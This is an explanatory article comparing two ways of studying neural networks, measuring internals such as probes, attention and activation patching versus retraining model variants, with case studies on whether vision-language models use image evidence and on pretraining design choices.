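# Measuring a neural model's internals versus retraining variants and observing outputs

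## Two ways to study a trained neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a predicted next word or a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets most of the numbers in those multiplications, which are called parameters. Training runs the network on batches of examples and, after each batch, shifts the parameters slightly to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Large networks have billions of parameters, and listing them would explain very little. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could write down a language model completely, as a single mathematical function, and still not be able to explain why it behaves as it does in a particular case.

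Researchers who want such an explanation have two main ways to look for it. They can measure quantities inside a trained network while it processes an input, or they can train several networks that differ in a chosen respect, such as their training text, and compare the outputs. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of models that process images and text together, calls the first approach intermediate measurement and the second output observation. The distinction applies to any network, with or without images, whose internals researchers can measure and which they can afford to train more than once.

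### A small transformer, step by step

Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. One example is a small transformer with 12 layers that receives the words "The capital of France is". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations in full.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are five. Each token has a vector, a list of 768 numbers in a model of this size, and each layer revises all five vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a decent model, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities.

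Within a layer, attention mixes information between positions, and then a feed-forward block transforms each vector by itself. The mixing happens in parallel units, the attention heads, of which this model has 12 per layer. For tokens i and j, a head computes a score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where q and k are short vectors that the head derives from the two tokens' representations, and d is their length (64 here). An exponential function then turns the scores for token i into shares that add up to 1:

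aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The share aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the head gives to token j's vector when updating token i. For example, when updating "is", a head might give a weight of 0.65 to "France", 0.15 to "capital" and the remaining 0.20 to the other three tokens combined. Ferrando and colleagues note that the weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little.

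Each token in this kind of model draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so a five-word prompt of five tokens gives 15 attention weights per head, or 2,160 across the 144 heads. The 12 layers also produce 60 representations, which contain 46,080 numbers in total. Anyone with the model's files can read all of these values, but knowing what they mean is difficult.

Training starts from random parameters. The model runs on a stretch of text (the forward pass), the training procedure compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and a second computation works back through the layers to find how each parameter affected the error (the backward pass). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle, often over many billions of tokens. Pretraining is the long first stage on broad material, and fine-tuning is further training on something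 narrower. The seed is the number the computer uses to generate the random starting parameters or the order of the data. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce different networks, usually with slightly different scores, so comparing only two runs can be misleading.

### Measuring inside, or training again

Nguyen and colleagues define intermediate measurement as the study of a model through its intermediate elements. Their examples include attention weights, divergences (measures of how far apart two distributions are) and probing metrics. Probing metrics come from a probe, which is itself a small trained model.

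Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the technique for image classifiers. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs labelled inputs through it, collects the representation h at some layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from h alone. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), and only W and b change during training. It takes one weighted sum of the numbers in h for each possible label, then converts the sums into probabilities with the same exponential function as above. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, since they measure the network at many points without affecting it. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the label can be decoded from that layer.

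Linear classifiers, called probes, were fitted at successive depths of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to predict the category of the object in the picture. Their error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. The error fell because the later layers made information about the object easier for a linear classifier to use, not because they added any. The last block's output depends on the object only through the pixels, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot carry more information about the object than the pixels do.

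In output observation, as the survey describes it, researchers vary some part of a model's pretraining setup, train the resulting variants, and look at how predictions or overall performance change. The survey's leading example is a 2021 study in which Hendricks and colleagues pretrained image-text models with different datasets, attention designs and training objectives.

As a simpler case, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) examines, among other things, whether a language model should be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. A model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers came within 3% of the loss (the average prediction error) of a model with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600. The comparison required no probes or attention maps, but the researchers had to choose what to hold constant, since adding layers at the same width also makes a model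 bigger. They narrowed the deeper models to keep the number of parameters roughly fixed, so both depth and width changed. Comparing variants that supposedly differ in one respect nearly always involves a choice like this.

Nguyen and colleagues write that observing outputs gives "immediately practical insights" into how models operate, but that researchers must run many experiments, which use a lot of computation, before they can draw significant conclusions. The praise seems right for somebody about to build a model, who gets a score for each option and can pick the best. It seems less clearly right for somebody who wants to know what an existing model is doing. The comparison by Kaplan and colleagues is useful to a builder, but it doesn't show what the 48 layers do differently from the 6 layers.

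### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the small transformer completes the prompt with "Paris". "Why?" can then mean at least four things.

Measuring a model's internals can directly test whether information is present, for example whether the vector at the last position shows that the prompt concerns France. A probe does this, but its results need careful interpretation because its accuracy depends partly on its own ability to learn the labels. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They gave the probe random labels, which it could learn only by memorising, and subtracted its accuracy on these from its accuracy on the real ones. Some probes scored well on the real labels and nearly as well on the random ones.

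A representation may contain information that the model's output does not depend on. Millière and Buckner give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. They found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

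To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene by changing something and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations (the numbers it computes along the way). They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace the activations of one component, such as a single attention head, with the stored ones. If the output moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the country and the output depended on it. Repeating this for each component shows roughly which ones the output depends on.

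Reading a finished network's internals cannot directly show where in training its information about capital cities came from. The source might be encyclopaedias, travel writing, or a peculiarity of the training objective. Even a successful probe does not establish that training put the information there. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. The direct test is to train a variant without the suspected source. If the variant fails on capital cities, the missing text was necessary, at least under that training recipe. If the variant succeeds, other text was sufficient, but the original model may still have learned its capitals from the text withheld from the variant.

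*What would change if the model were built differently?* For example, would "Paris" still be the top prediction with half the layers or a different objective? Output observation addresses this directly, since the variants are the different builds. A designer is interested in the variants themselves, while someone tracing the origin of an ability uses them as evidence about a different model.

Researchers can also combine the two methods by training variants and then probing each one, which connects what was in the training data to what can be decoded from the model afterwards. Belinkov regards this as close to the ideal. Most published comparisons involve models that differ in both architecture and data, so nobody can tell which of the two produced a difference. He would like to see different architectures trained on the same data, or one architecture trained on different data, but there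 were few such experiments when he wrote.

### Hard cases

Activation patching fits neither of the survey's definitions. The researcher observes outputs but doesn't train variants, and changes the model's computation, which a measurement would not do. Interventions are best treated as a third kind of evidence. They work like experiments, but because the parameters stay fixed, the compute they need is closer to that of measurement than that of retraining.

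The word "ablation" is especially confusing because people use it for two different experiments: deleting an attention head from a finished model, and training a model that never had the head. Deletion shows what the finished model depends on, but Millière and Buckner warn that even this is hard to interpret, because networks spread information over many units and damaging a few of them disturbs the rest. A model trained without the head can learn to do the same work by other means, so it may perform well even if deleting the head from the finished model severely harms its performance.

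Removing part of the input is also an intervention. In the basic version described by Ferrando and colleagues, researchers delete token i, run the model again, and take the drop in the probability of the original output as the importance of that token. When the input contains the same clue twice, deleting one copy may change little even if the model uses it, so the usual conclusion that the token had no influence can be wrong. For example, if a prompt mentions both France and the Eiffel Tower, either one could be deleted without much effect on the probability of "Paris". Deleting a token may also make the input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and then part of the drop occurs because the input is unusual, not because the token is missing.

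Fine-tuning a copy of a model produces a variant, so comparing several fine-tuned copies counts as observing outputs. The comparison shows the effects of the fine-tuning. If a copy becomes rude after training on rude text, researchers have learned how that text affects this model, but little about why the model was polite before.

The survey seems to misplace one experiment. Under output observation, it lists a study from *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) of how much knowledge of language there is in two image-text models, UNITER and LXMERT. According to the survey, the researchers removed the parts concerned with vision and fine-tuned the models on SentEval, a collection of language tests. *Behind the Scene* instead describes extracting word representations from the pretrained models, with text as the only input, and running nine SentEval tasks on every layer to report the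 best layer for each task. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) explains that the toolkit fits a logistic regression or a small network on top of sentence representations that the user supplies. *Universal Sentence Representation Learning with Conditional Masked Language Model* (2020), which uses the same toolkit, states that the encoder stays fixed. Since only the classifier on top is trained, the experiment is a probe and belongs under intermediate measurement.

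Cao and colleagues suggest that UNITER did better than LXMERT on these tasks because it started from the parameters of BERT, an earlier text-only model. If they are right, the same model would do worse without BERT's parameters at the start. Comparing UNITER with LXMERT can't establish this, because the two differ in many other ways. Testing it would require training two versions of one model, one starting from BERT's parameters and one not.

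### What each method costs

The survey doesn't say how much computation output observation requires, but it can be approximated well by counting FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). In a forward pass, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many because, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains, it computes derivatives for both the parameters and the activations, and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per token, or 6ND for D tokens, while a measurement on T tokens takes 2NT. Training one variant takes about 6ND / 2NT = 3D/T times as much computation as one measurement.

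In what became the standard version of this rule, Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding parameters (the table of initial token vectors) out of N and ignore a part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. The second omission causes little error when the number of entries in each token vector is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. The factor of 6 is also approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts it between about 5 and 8, depending on the architecture. These approximations matter little when the quantities being compared differ by several orders of magnitude.

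For a model with N = 1 billion parameters and D = 100 billion training tokens, training one variant takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and a measurement on T = 1 million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵, a ratio of 300,000. The table adds intermediate cases, with the time each would take on hardware that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Procedure | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read activations over 1 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 seconds |
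| Fine-tune a copy on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 minute |
| Patch 144 components in turn, 1 million tokens each | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5 minutes |
| Train one variant | 6 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |
| Train five variants with three seeds each | 9 × 10²¹ | 104 days |

A probe adds very little compute to the first row. With ten possible labels and representations of 768 numbers, it has 7,680 weights, and training it for a hundred passes over a million stored representations takes about 5 × 10¹² FLOPs. Some probes are much larger. Alain and Bengio found that the early layers of one image model produced so many numbers that a single probe took up more storage than the model, so they had to use a subset of those numbers.

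The fine-tuning figure comes from the same rule, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies to both stages of training. The figure explains why far more recent work compares fine-tuned copies than pretrained variants.

In the last row, the seeds triple the total. They are hard to do without, because a one-point gap between two variants means little if two runs of the same variant also differ by a point. Testing combinations requires even more runs, since three design choices with four options each give 64 variants before any are repeated with different seeds. Cao and colleagues recommended their probes partly on the grounds that fine-tuning takes time, while a probe can quickly check a model that is still in training.

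These ratios all leave out the compute used to train the model being measured. That doesn't matter to a group that downloads a public model, but a group that has to train its own uses 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs before it can measure anything. Its saving over a comparison of two variants with one seed each then shrinks from a factor of hundreds of thousands to a factor of two. Public models can also reduce the compute needed to compare variants. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) studied how performance grows with training by using checkpoints (copies saved partway through a run) that the Pythia and OLMo projects had released, so it didn't require pretraining a new language model.

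## Does a vision-language model use the image?

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text as input, and it can often answer questions about the picture without using it. Most bananas are yellow, so a model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana may have used the picture or only what it learned from text. Its test score is the same either way. Since at least 2020, researchers have tried to tell the difference by measuring models' internals, but the early measurements were hard to interpret.

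### Attention and clustering in early models

Cao and colleagues tested UNITER and LXMERT for knowledge of language and also examined how the two models combine text and images. Each model receives a caption and a set of image regions, typically 36, which a separate object detector picks out and converts into vectors. UNITER is a single-stream model, in which one transformer processes words and regions together and any token can attend to any other. LXMERT is a two-stream model that processes words and regions separately at first and passes information between them only in its last five layers.

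UNITER's input begins with an extra token, the CLS token, which corresponds to no word or region. It collects information from the other tokens, and for later tasks a classifier takes its final vector as a summary of the picture and the text. Cao and colleagues treated the attention that this token gives to each modality (text or image) as a sign of which one matters more. For a head j and a modality M, they defined modality importance as

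I(M, j) = Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over the tokens i that belong to M

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the CLS token gives to token i in head j. Suppose a head gives weights totalling 0.5 to the words, 0.3 to the regions and 0.2 to the CLS token itself and a separator token. Its modality importance is then 0.5 for text and 0.3 for the image, and the remaining 0.2 counts towards neither.

On Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photographs, text had the higher average score, especially in the middle layers. This is surprising because a head that spread its attention evenly would give more of it to the image, since the captions usually have far fewer than 36 words. Cao and colleagues inferred that UNITER relies more on text than on the image when it makes a prediction.

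The attention weights don't establish that. By the middle layers, a word's vector may already contain information about the picture, because words attend to image regions in the layers below. The CLS token could then get information about the girl in the photograph by attending to the word "girl". Information probably also flows from the caption to the image regions. In about 15% of the heads, for most examples, at least one image region gave over half of its attention to the caption.

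Cao and colleagues also measured how much the vectors of words and regions mix. For each example and layer, they ran k-means with k = 2, which divides the vectors into two groups so that each vector lies close to the average of its own group. They then used normalized mutual information to score how well these groups matched the true division into words and regions. The score is 1 if one group contains all the words and the other all the regions, and 0 if the groups are unrelated to that division.

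On Flickr30k, UNITER's score rose from 0.36 at the first layer to 0.41 at the fourth, but had fallen to 0.20 by the last. LXMERT's score mostly rose across its five shared layers, from 0.42 at the first to 0.75 at the fourth, then fell to 0.43 at the last. The pattern was similar on photographs from another collection, Visual Genome. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's two kinds of vector stay separate because the model has different parameters for each modality, while UNITER uses the same parameters for both.

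These scores describe where vectors lie, which is only loosely connected to whether the model uses the image. They don't show whether a prediction would change if the image did. K-means finds the most prominent division among the vectors, so words and regions may still be easy to separate along a less prominent direction when the score is low. A high score doesn't mean that words and regions are isolated from each other either. They attend to each other in all of LXMERT's shared layers, including both the one that scores 0.75 and the one that scores 0.43.

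### Removing the picture or the caption

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, ran that test on five image-text models, including versions of UNITER and LXMERT. All five had the same pretraining data and starting parameters, and the results are averages over ten seeds. In one task, a model had to fill in a hidden phrase in a caption, such as "girl". Frank and colleagues measured its error with the whole picture, without the regions that showed the girl, and without any picture. In the reverse task, the model had to identify the object in a hidden image region with the whole caption, without the phrase for that object, or without any caption.

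To remove a region, they replaced its vector with the average region vector. This keeps the input fairly close to the training data, which reduces the risk that the model's predictions get worse only because the input is out-of-distribution.

Removing the picture reduced performance on hidden words by up to 25%. Removing the caption raised the error on hidden regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing the matching phrase raised it by 0.5% to 3%. The two tasks use different error measures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large. BERT, a text-only model given further training on the same kind of captions, had an average error of 5.39 bits on the hidden words. The image-text models generally did better than this with the picture and worse without it, which confirms that the picture mattered.

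The picture clearly affected predictions about the text, but the text hardly affected predictions about the picture. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the attention scores, in which text is the modality that matters. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because Cao and colleagues measured the CLS token's attention, while Frank and colleagues tested predictions at hidden words and regions. Frank and colleagues also didn't compare the picture with the rest of the caption, which may well matter more for guessing a missing word. Still, the attention totals gave no reason to expect the asymmetry, and removing the input revealed it in an average of nine minutes on an ordinary processor.

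To try to explain the asymmetry, Frank and colleagues pretrained model variants, and each run took five days on a graphics card, about 800 times as long as one of their ablations. Hendricks and colleagues also pretrained variants that year. Frank and colleagues changed the training objective for image regions, started from random parameters instead of BERT's, trained on images before adding text, and varied how many overlapping regions they hid along with the target. None of these changes made the models rely noticeably more on captions.

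Frank and colleagues then examined the training labels for the regions, which came from the object detector. In the examples where they could compare the detector's top label with a human label, the two matched only 38% of the time. A caption is little help in predicting labels that are mostly wrong, so the labels may well be the cause. They did not test this by pretraining a variant on clean labels.

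### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Most current vision-language models instead use a vision encoder, itself a trained network, to convert patches of the image into vectors. A small connecting network turns these vectors into image tokens, and a large language model processes the image tokens followed by the question. When such a model describes a red traffic light as green, the encoder may have failed to capture the colour, or the language model may have received the information and not used it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but fixing the first problem requires a better encoder or a sharper input image, while fixing the second requires changing the language model or how it attends to the image.

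In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found signs that vision-language models leave visual evidence unused on six tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. The models often answered at chance level, although their vision encoders had representations suited to the tasks. They report that probes did about as well at every layer of the full model as on the encoder alone, so the information was still present in the later layers.

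Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common each kind of error is. They asked two models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, questions such as "What is the color of the car?" about photographs from a set of 6,074. The models had to choose from a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

The probe, VELens, starts from the image tokens that cover the car. At every layer, it multiplies each token's vector by the matrix that the language model normally applies after its last layer to score the words in its vocabulary. This technique, the logit lens, ranks all the words for each image token. If the car is yellow, a token's score is the share of rival colour words that rank below "yellow", so a token scores 0.9 if "yellow" ranks above nine of its ten rivals. The probe averages these scores within each layer, and a logistic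 regression uses the averages from all layers to decide whether evidence for "yellow" is present. Image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so this evidence cannot come from the question's wording.

Another probe tests whether the model has located the car, and the version based on attention weights worked best. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as encoded only if both probes succeed. Together, the probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) The probes detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

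Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, and m the share of errors in which the probe detects nothing. Let m₀ be the share in which it detects nothing among only those errors where the evidence really is missing. Such errors make up 1 − μ of the total, and the probe may also detect nothing in some of the others, so

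m ≥ m₀(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m / m₀

Nobody can observe m₀, so Veikherman and colleagues add noise to the object in each image, measure how often the probe then detects nothing, and assume that m₀ is at least as high. This gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, m is 15.6%, so the bound implies that the probe detected nothing in about 69% of the noisy images. They get an upper bound by a similar argument, using images with the background blurred to make the object stand out. The blurring hardly changed the detection rate, so the upper bound is not very informative.

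The lower bound depends on whether m₀ is as high as 69%. Noise damages every clue in the object's region, but a clean image with missing evidence may still contain clues that mislead the probe. The image tokens for a table might rank "wood" highly because tables are often wooden, even if the encoder captured nothing about this table's surface. If the probe detected nothing in only 40% of the cases with missing evidence, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 61%.

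Some of the answers marked wrong may not be errors. Veikherman and colleagues merged many of the dataset's labels to get short lists of options, and "octagonal" became "triangular", so a model that calls a stop sign round is marked wrong. This affects only some of the shape questions, and the results for colour and material follow the same pattern.

An intervention gives some independent support for this diagnosis. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention from the question to the object's image tokens by about seven, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without, and made just under 5% of the right answers wrong. The difference is in the predicted direction, but about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. The corrections among errors without detected evidence suggest that the probe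 misses some evidence or that changed answers are sometimes right by luck.

The proportions must also depend on the kind of question. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) attributes failures on fine details mainly to missing evidence, because models shrink high-resolution images before encoding them. A large yellow car is still recognizable after shrinking, but a distant number plate may no longer be legible. Applying the 84.4% to visual errors in general would therefore be a mistake.

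### Answers that stay the same

Another way to detect unused evidence is to change the picture and check whether the answer changes too. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that the question was about and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / p′(t) ), summed over all tokens t

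where p(t) is the probability of token t with the clear image and p′(t) its probability with the blurred one. Zhang counted an example as insensitive if the result was below 0.05. For a yes-or-no question, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 82% would still count as insensitive.

Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the examples were insensitive. The models do use images to some extent. In a sample of 200 examples, about 42% were insensitive when the relevant region was blurred for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 6% were when the whole image was blurred. Zhang then used 83 insensitive examples to train a linear probe on each model's vision encoder to distinguish blurred from clear images. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of the examples.

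Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of about 0.7, which exaggerates the effect. Random guessing would give the probe an accuracy of 0.5, and a model that ignores the image never changes its answer, so the gap would be 0.5 even if the encoder contained no information about the blur. Zhang also chose the 83 examples because Qwen3-VL barely responded to them, which partly explains the low rate of changed answers.

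Detecting blur is also different from having the evidence for an answer. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, the answer to whether there is a spoon should stay "yes". Qwen3-VL's mixed error rates are consistent with this. On POPE, which asks whether objects are present, the model got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of examples wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth.

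Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, avoid this problem by editing pictures so that the correct answer changes, which means a model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong on one of them. For example, they ask how many legs an ostrich has when it has two in the original picture and three in the edited version. In 197 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number for 138 of the original pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer to both pictures.

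Zhou and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe at each layer to predict the count from the vector of the prompt's last token. They then examined the failures in which the model gave the usual number, using only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out data. In 49.8% of these failures, the probe gave the true count a probability above one half at some intermediate layer before its prediction shifted to the usual number. The share was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. These shares are lower than those in *Encoded but Unused*, but they still include many errors in which the model represented the right count at an intermediate layer and didn't output it.

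To find where the count begins to affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues used activation patching. They took the last token's vector at one layer from the run on the edited picture, put it into the run on the original, and measured the change in the log-odds of the edited picture's true count against the usual count. Patching at layer 26 raised the log-odds by 0.067, at layer 27 by 0.223, and at the final layer by 0.301. Nearly all of the jump at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step. Even the largest increase is small, multiplying the odds of "three" against "two" by only about 1.35.

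The earlier layers may still be important even though replacements there have a weak effect. Each replacement changes only one token's vector, so later layers can still collect information about two legs from the image tokens, which come from the original picture.

Zhou and colleagues also blurred whole images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Averaged over the benchmarks, between 29% and 48% of answers never changed, depending on the model. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the unchanged answers were right 93.3% of the time. They conclude that benchmarks reward answers that are insensitive to visual detail. For yes-or-no questions, a more charitable explanation is that a model uses clear pictures properly but answers "no" whenever it can't make anything out. Such a model would also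 keep all its correct "no" answers under heavy blur.

An unchanged answer can also hide a change inside the model. Lan and Walter (2026) removed a substantial share of the image tokens in *Seeing without Looking*, and scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark barely fell. Even when the answer stayed the same, the model's internal support for it could be weaker.

We learn less from interventions when the model was already failing. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. The model identified an arrow's direction 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance, although linear probes could decode the direction from the model's vectors. Yoshida and colleagues then found the positions where a property was decodable, replaced the vectors there with an uninformative average, and compared the effect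 with that of replacing the same number of vectors at random positions.

At the last encoder layer Yoshida and colleagues tested, accuracy on node shape fell 55.7 percentage points further than in the random comparison, so the model had been using that information. Accuracy on arrow direction barely changed, but it started near chance and had little room to fall. The arrow signal may also be weak, since they counted anything above chance as decodable.

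### Testing the repair

Distinguishing missing evidence from unused evidence helps researchers decide what to fix. If most errors on a task come from unused evidence, a better vision encoder is unlikely to help much, and a cheap measurement could prevent an expensive training run. But the diagnosis is a prediction about a repaired model, and researchers seldom train that model. Veikherman and colleagues changed a model's attention without retraining it, and they needed to know in advance where the object was. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in several model families by highlighting the relevant parts of the image, also without training. Zhang proposes retraining with extra weight on the insensitive examples but leaves it for later work.

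Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, trained repaired models. In their task, a model must decide which of four shapes in one image matches a shape in another. With random squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 29.0% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Picking the shape with the closest matching vector inside the model gave 74.2% at the best layer. With familiar shapes such as stars, this vector comparison gave 100%, and the model itself reached 97.3% when it could reason in words first. Shahgir and colleagues suspected that the model matches things by name and fails when it has no name for them.

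They first fine-tuned the model to name the squiggles, using exercises that never required comparing two images. Its accuracy on the matching task rose to 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with people's names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma3-4B also improved, from 30.5% to between 41.0% and 65.1%, but random strings worked best for it.

They also fine-tuned the original models directly on 1,000 examples of the matching task. Qwen then scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity, and over 90% on small and medium-sized mazes, which it had never seen in training and had no names for. Its accuracy at matching faces rose by 16%. Names can evidently make the visual information usable, but the model can also learn to compare shapes without them.

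A modest amount of training made a large difference, which supports the diagnosis that the model wasn't using evidence it already had, but these results don't show which part of the model improved. The fine-tuned scores of 86.0% and 98.7% are well above the 74.2% obtained by comparing the original vectors, so either that comparison missed some of the information or fine-tuning improved the representations too. Training only the vision encoder in one variant and only the language model in another would help separate these explanations. Fu and colleagues favour the language model as the source of the improvement, because adjusting it did most to overcome biases in the multiple-choice answers and improve attention to the image.

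The problem may also shrink as models grow. On unfamiliar faces, Shahgir and colleagues found a gap of 29.7 points between the vector comparison and the best answers of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but only 8.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. On squiggles, the gap fell from 45.2 to 29.0 points.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pictures like the three-legged ostrich, and its accuracy on questions about such pictures rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training pictures came from the same collection as the test questions, so some of the gain may come from memorizing particular pictures. When they copied only the fine-tuned model's middle layers into the original model, accuracy reached 24.3%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on later layers, which agrees with the patching results. But accuracy may also have been low because layers from two different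 models work badly together.

A signal that predicts errors very well may still be useless for training. *Look Where It Counts* gives a model either the relevant region of an image or an irrelevant one, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to its own answer. Combined with the model's confidence, this comparison predicted which answers were correct with an AUC of up to 0.99. A small pilot then used the same signal to guide fine-tuning, but none of the three fine-tuned versions beat the original model, and applying the signal more aggressively lowered accuracy.

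## Which design choices make an image-text model work?

Designing an image-text model means choosing its training data, how words and pictures attend to each other, and its training objectives. In *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021) built one model and pretrained it repeatedly, varying these choices to separate their effects. The study is the survey's leading example of observing outputs. Its models are small by current standards, but researchers who retrain much larger ones still face the same problems.

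Hendricks and colleagues decided against probes because a probe's accuracy depends on more than the quality of the representations. They also put less trust in scores after fine-tuning, which depend heavily on the fine-tuning procedure and the amount of data. Their main test was zero-shot image retrieval, where "zero-shot" means that the model has not trained on the collection used for the test. The model receives a caption and must find the matching photograph among 1,000 from the Flickr30k collection or 5,000 from the MSCOCO collection. The score, recall at 1, is the percentage of captions for which the model ranks the right photograph first, so guessing would give 0.1% on Flickr30k.

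The standard model has six layers for text alone, then six in which words and image regions exchange information. As in UNITER and LXMERT, an object detector supplies the regions. The model trains on three objectives at once:

- Masked language modelling hides some words of the caption, and the model predicts them from the other words and the picture.
- Masked region modelling hides some regions, and the model predicts the detector's labels for them.
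- Image-text matching presents a caption and a picture, and the model decides whether they belong together.

Hendricks and colleagues trained a simple baseline on the same 2.7 million captioned pictures to find out whether a large dataset was enough by itself. The baseline turns the caption into one vector and the average of the image regions into another, then computes a matching score from their product. Words and regions never attend to each other. The baseline scored 25.4 on Flickr30k, compared with 41.9 for the standard model.

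ViLBERT, an earlier model with a very similar design and the same source of training data, scored 31.9. The ten-point gap apparently came from small differences that nobody had set out to study.

### Six sets of captions

Hendricks and colleagues pretrained the standard model on each of six datasets. The last column of the table gives the share of a caption's words that also appear among the detector's labels, which is a rough measure of how well the text describes the pictures.

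| Dataset | Images | Captions | Source of the text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 83,000 | 592,000 | Annotators | 0.42 |
| Visual Genome | 110,000 | 5.4 million | Annotators, one region at a time | 0.82 |
| MSCOCO-narratives | 83,000 | 230,000 | Annotators' narration | 0.27 |
| Open Images narratives | 500,000 | 1.3 million | Annotators' narration | 0.25 |
| SBU | 1 million | 1 million | Flickr users | 0.14 |
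| Conceptual Captions | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | Web pages | 0.11 |

Larger datasets usually gave better results, but SBU did worse than MSCOCO on every task despite having twelve times as many pictures. The wording of the captions is one likely reason, since MSCOCO also did much better than MSCOCO-narratives, which contains the same pictures. Hendricks and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of each dataset and measured its perplexity on the test captions, which is lower when the model predicts them better. Among the three datasets with about 100,000 pictures, those with lower perplexity gave better retrieval.

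Perplexity doesn't explain SBU's poor result, since SBU had lower perplexity than the Open Images narratives and twice as many pictures but did worse. Hendricks and colleagues suspect that many SBU captions don't describe their pictures, and SBU's lower overlap (0.14 against 0.25) fits this. But Conceptual Captions has an even lower overlap and was one of the two best datasets. Either its size made up for the noise or overlap is a poor measure of noise. Training a variant on SBU's pictures with new captions would be a better test.

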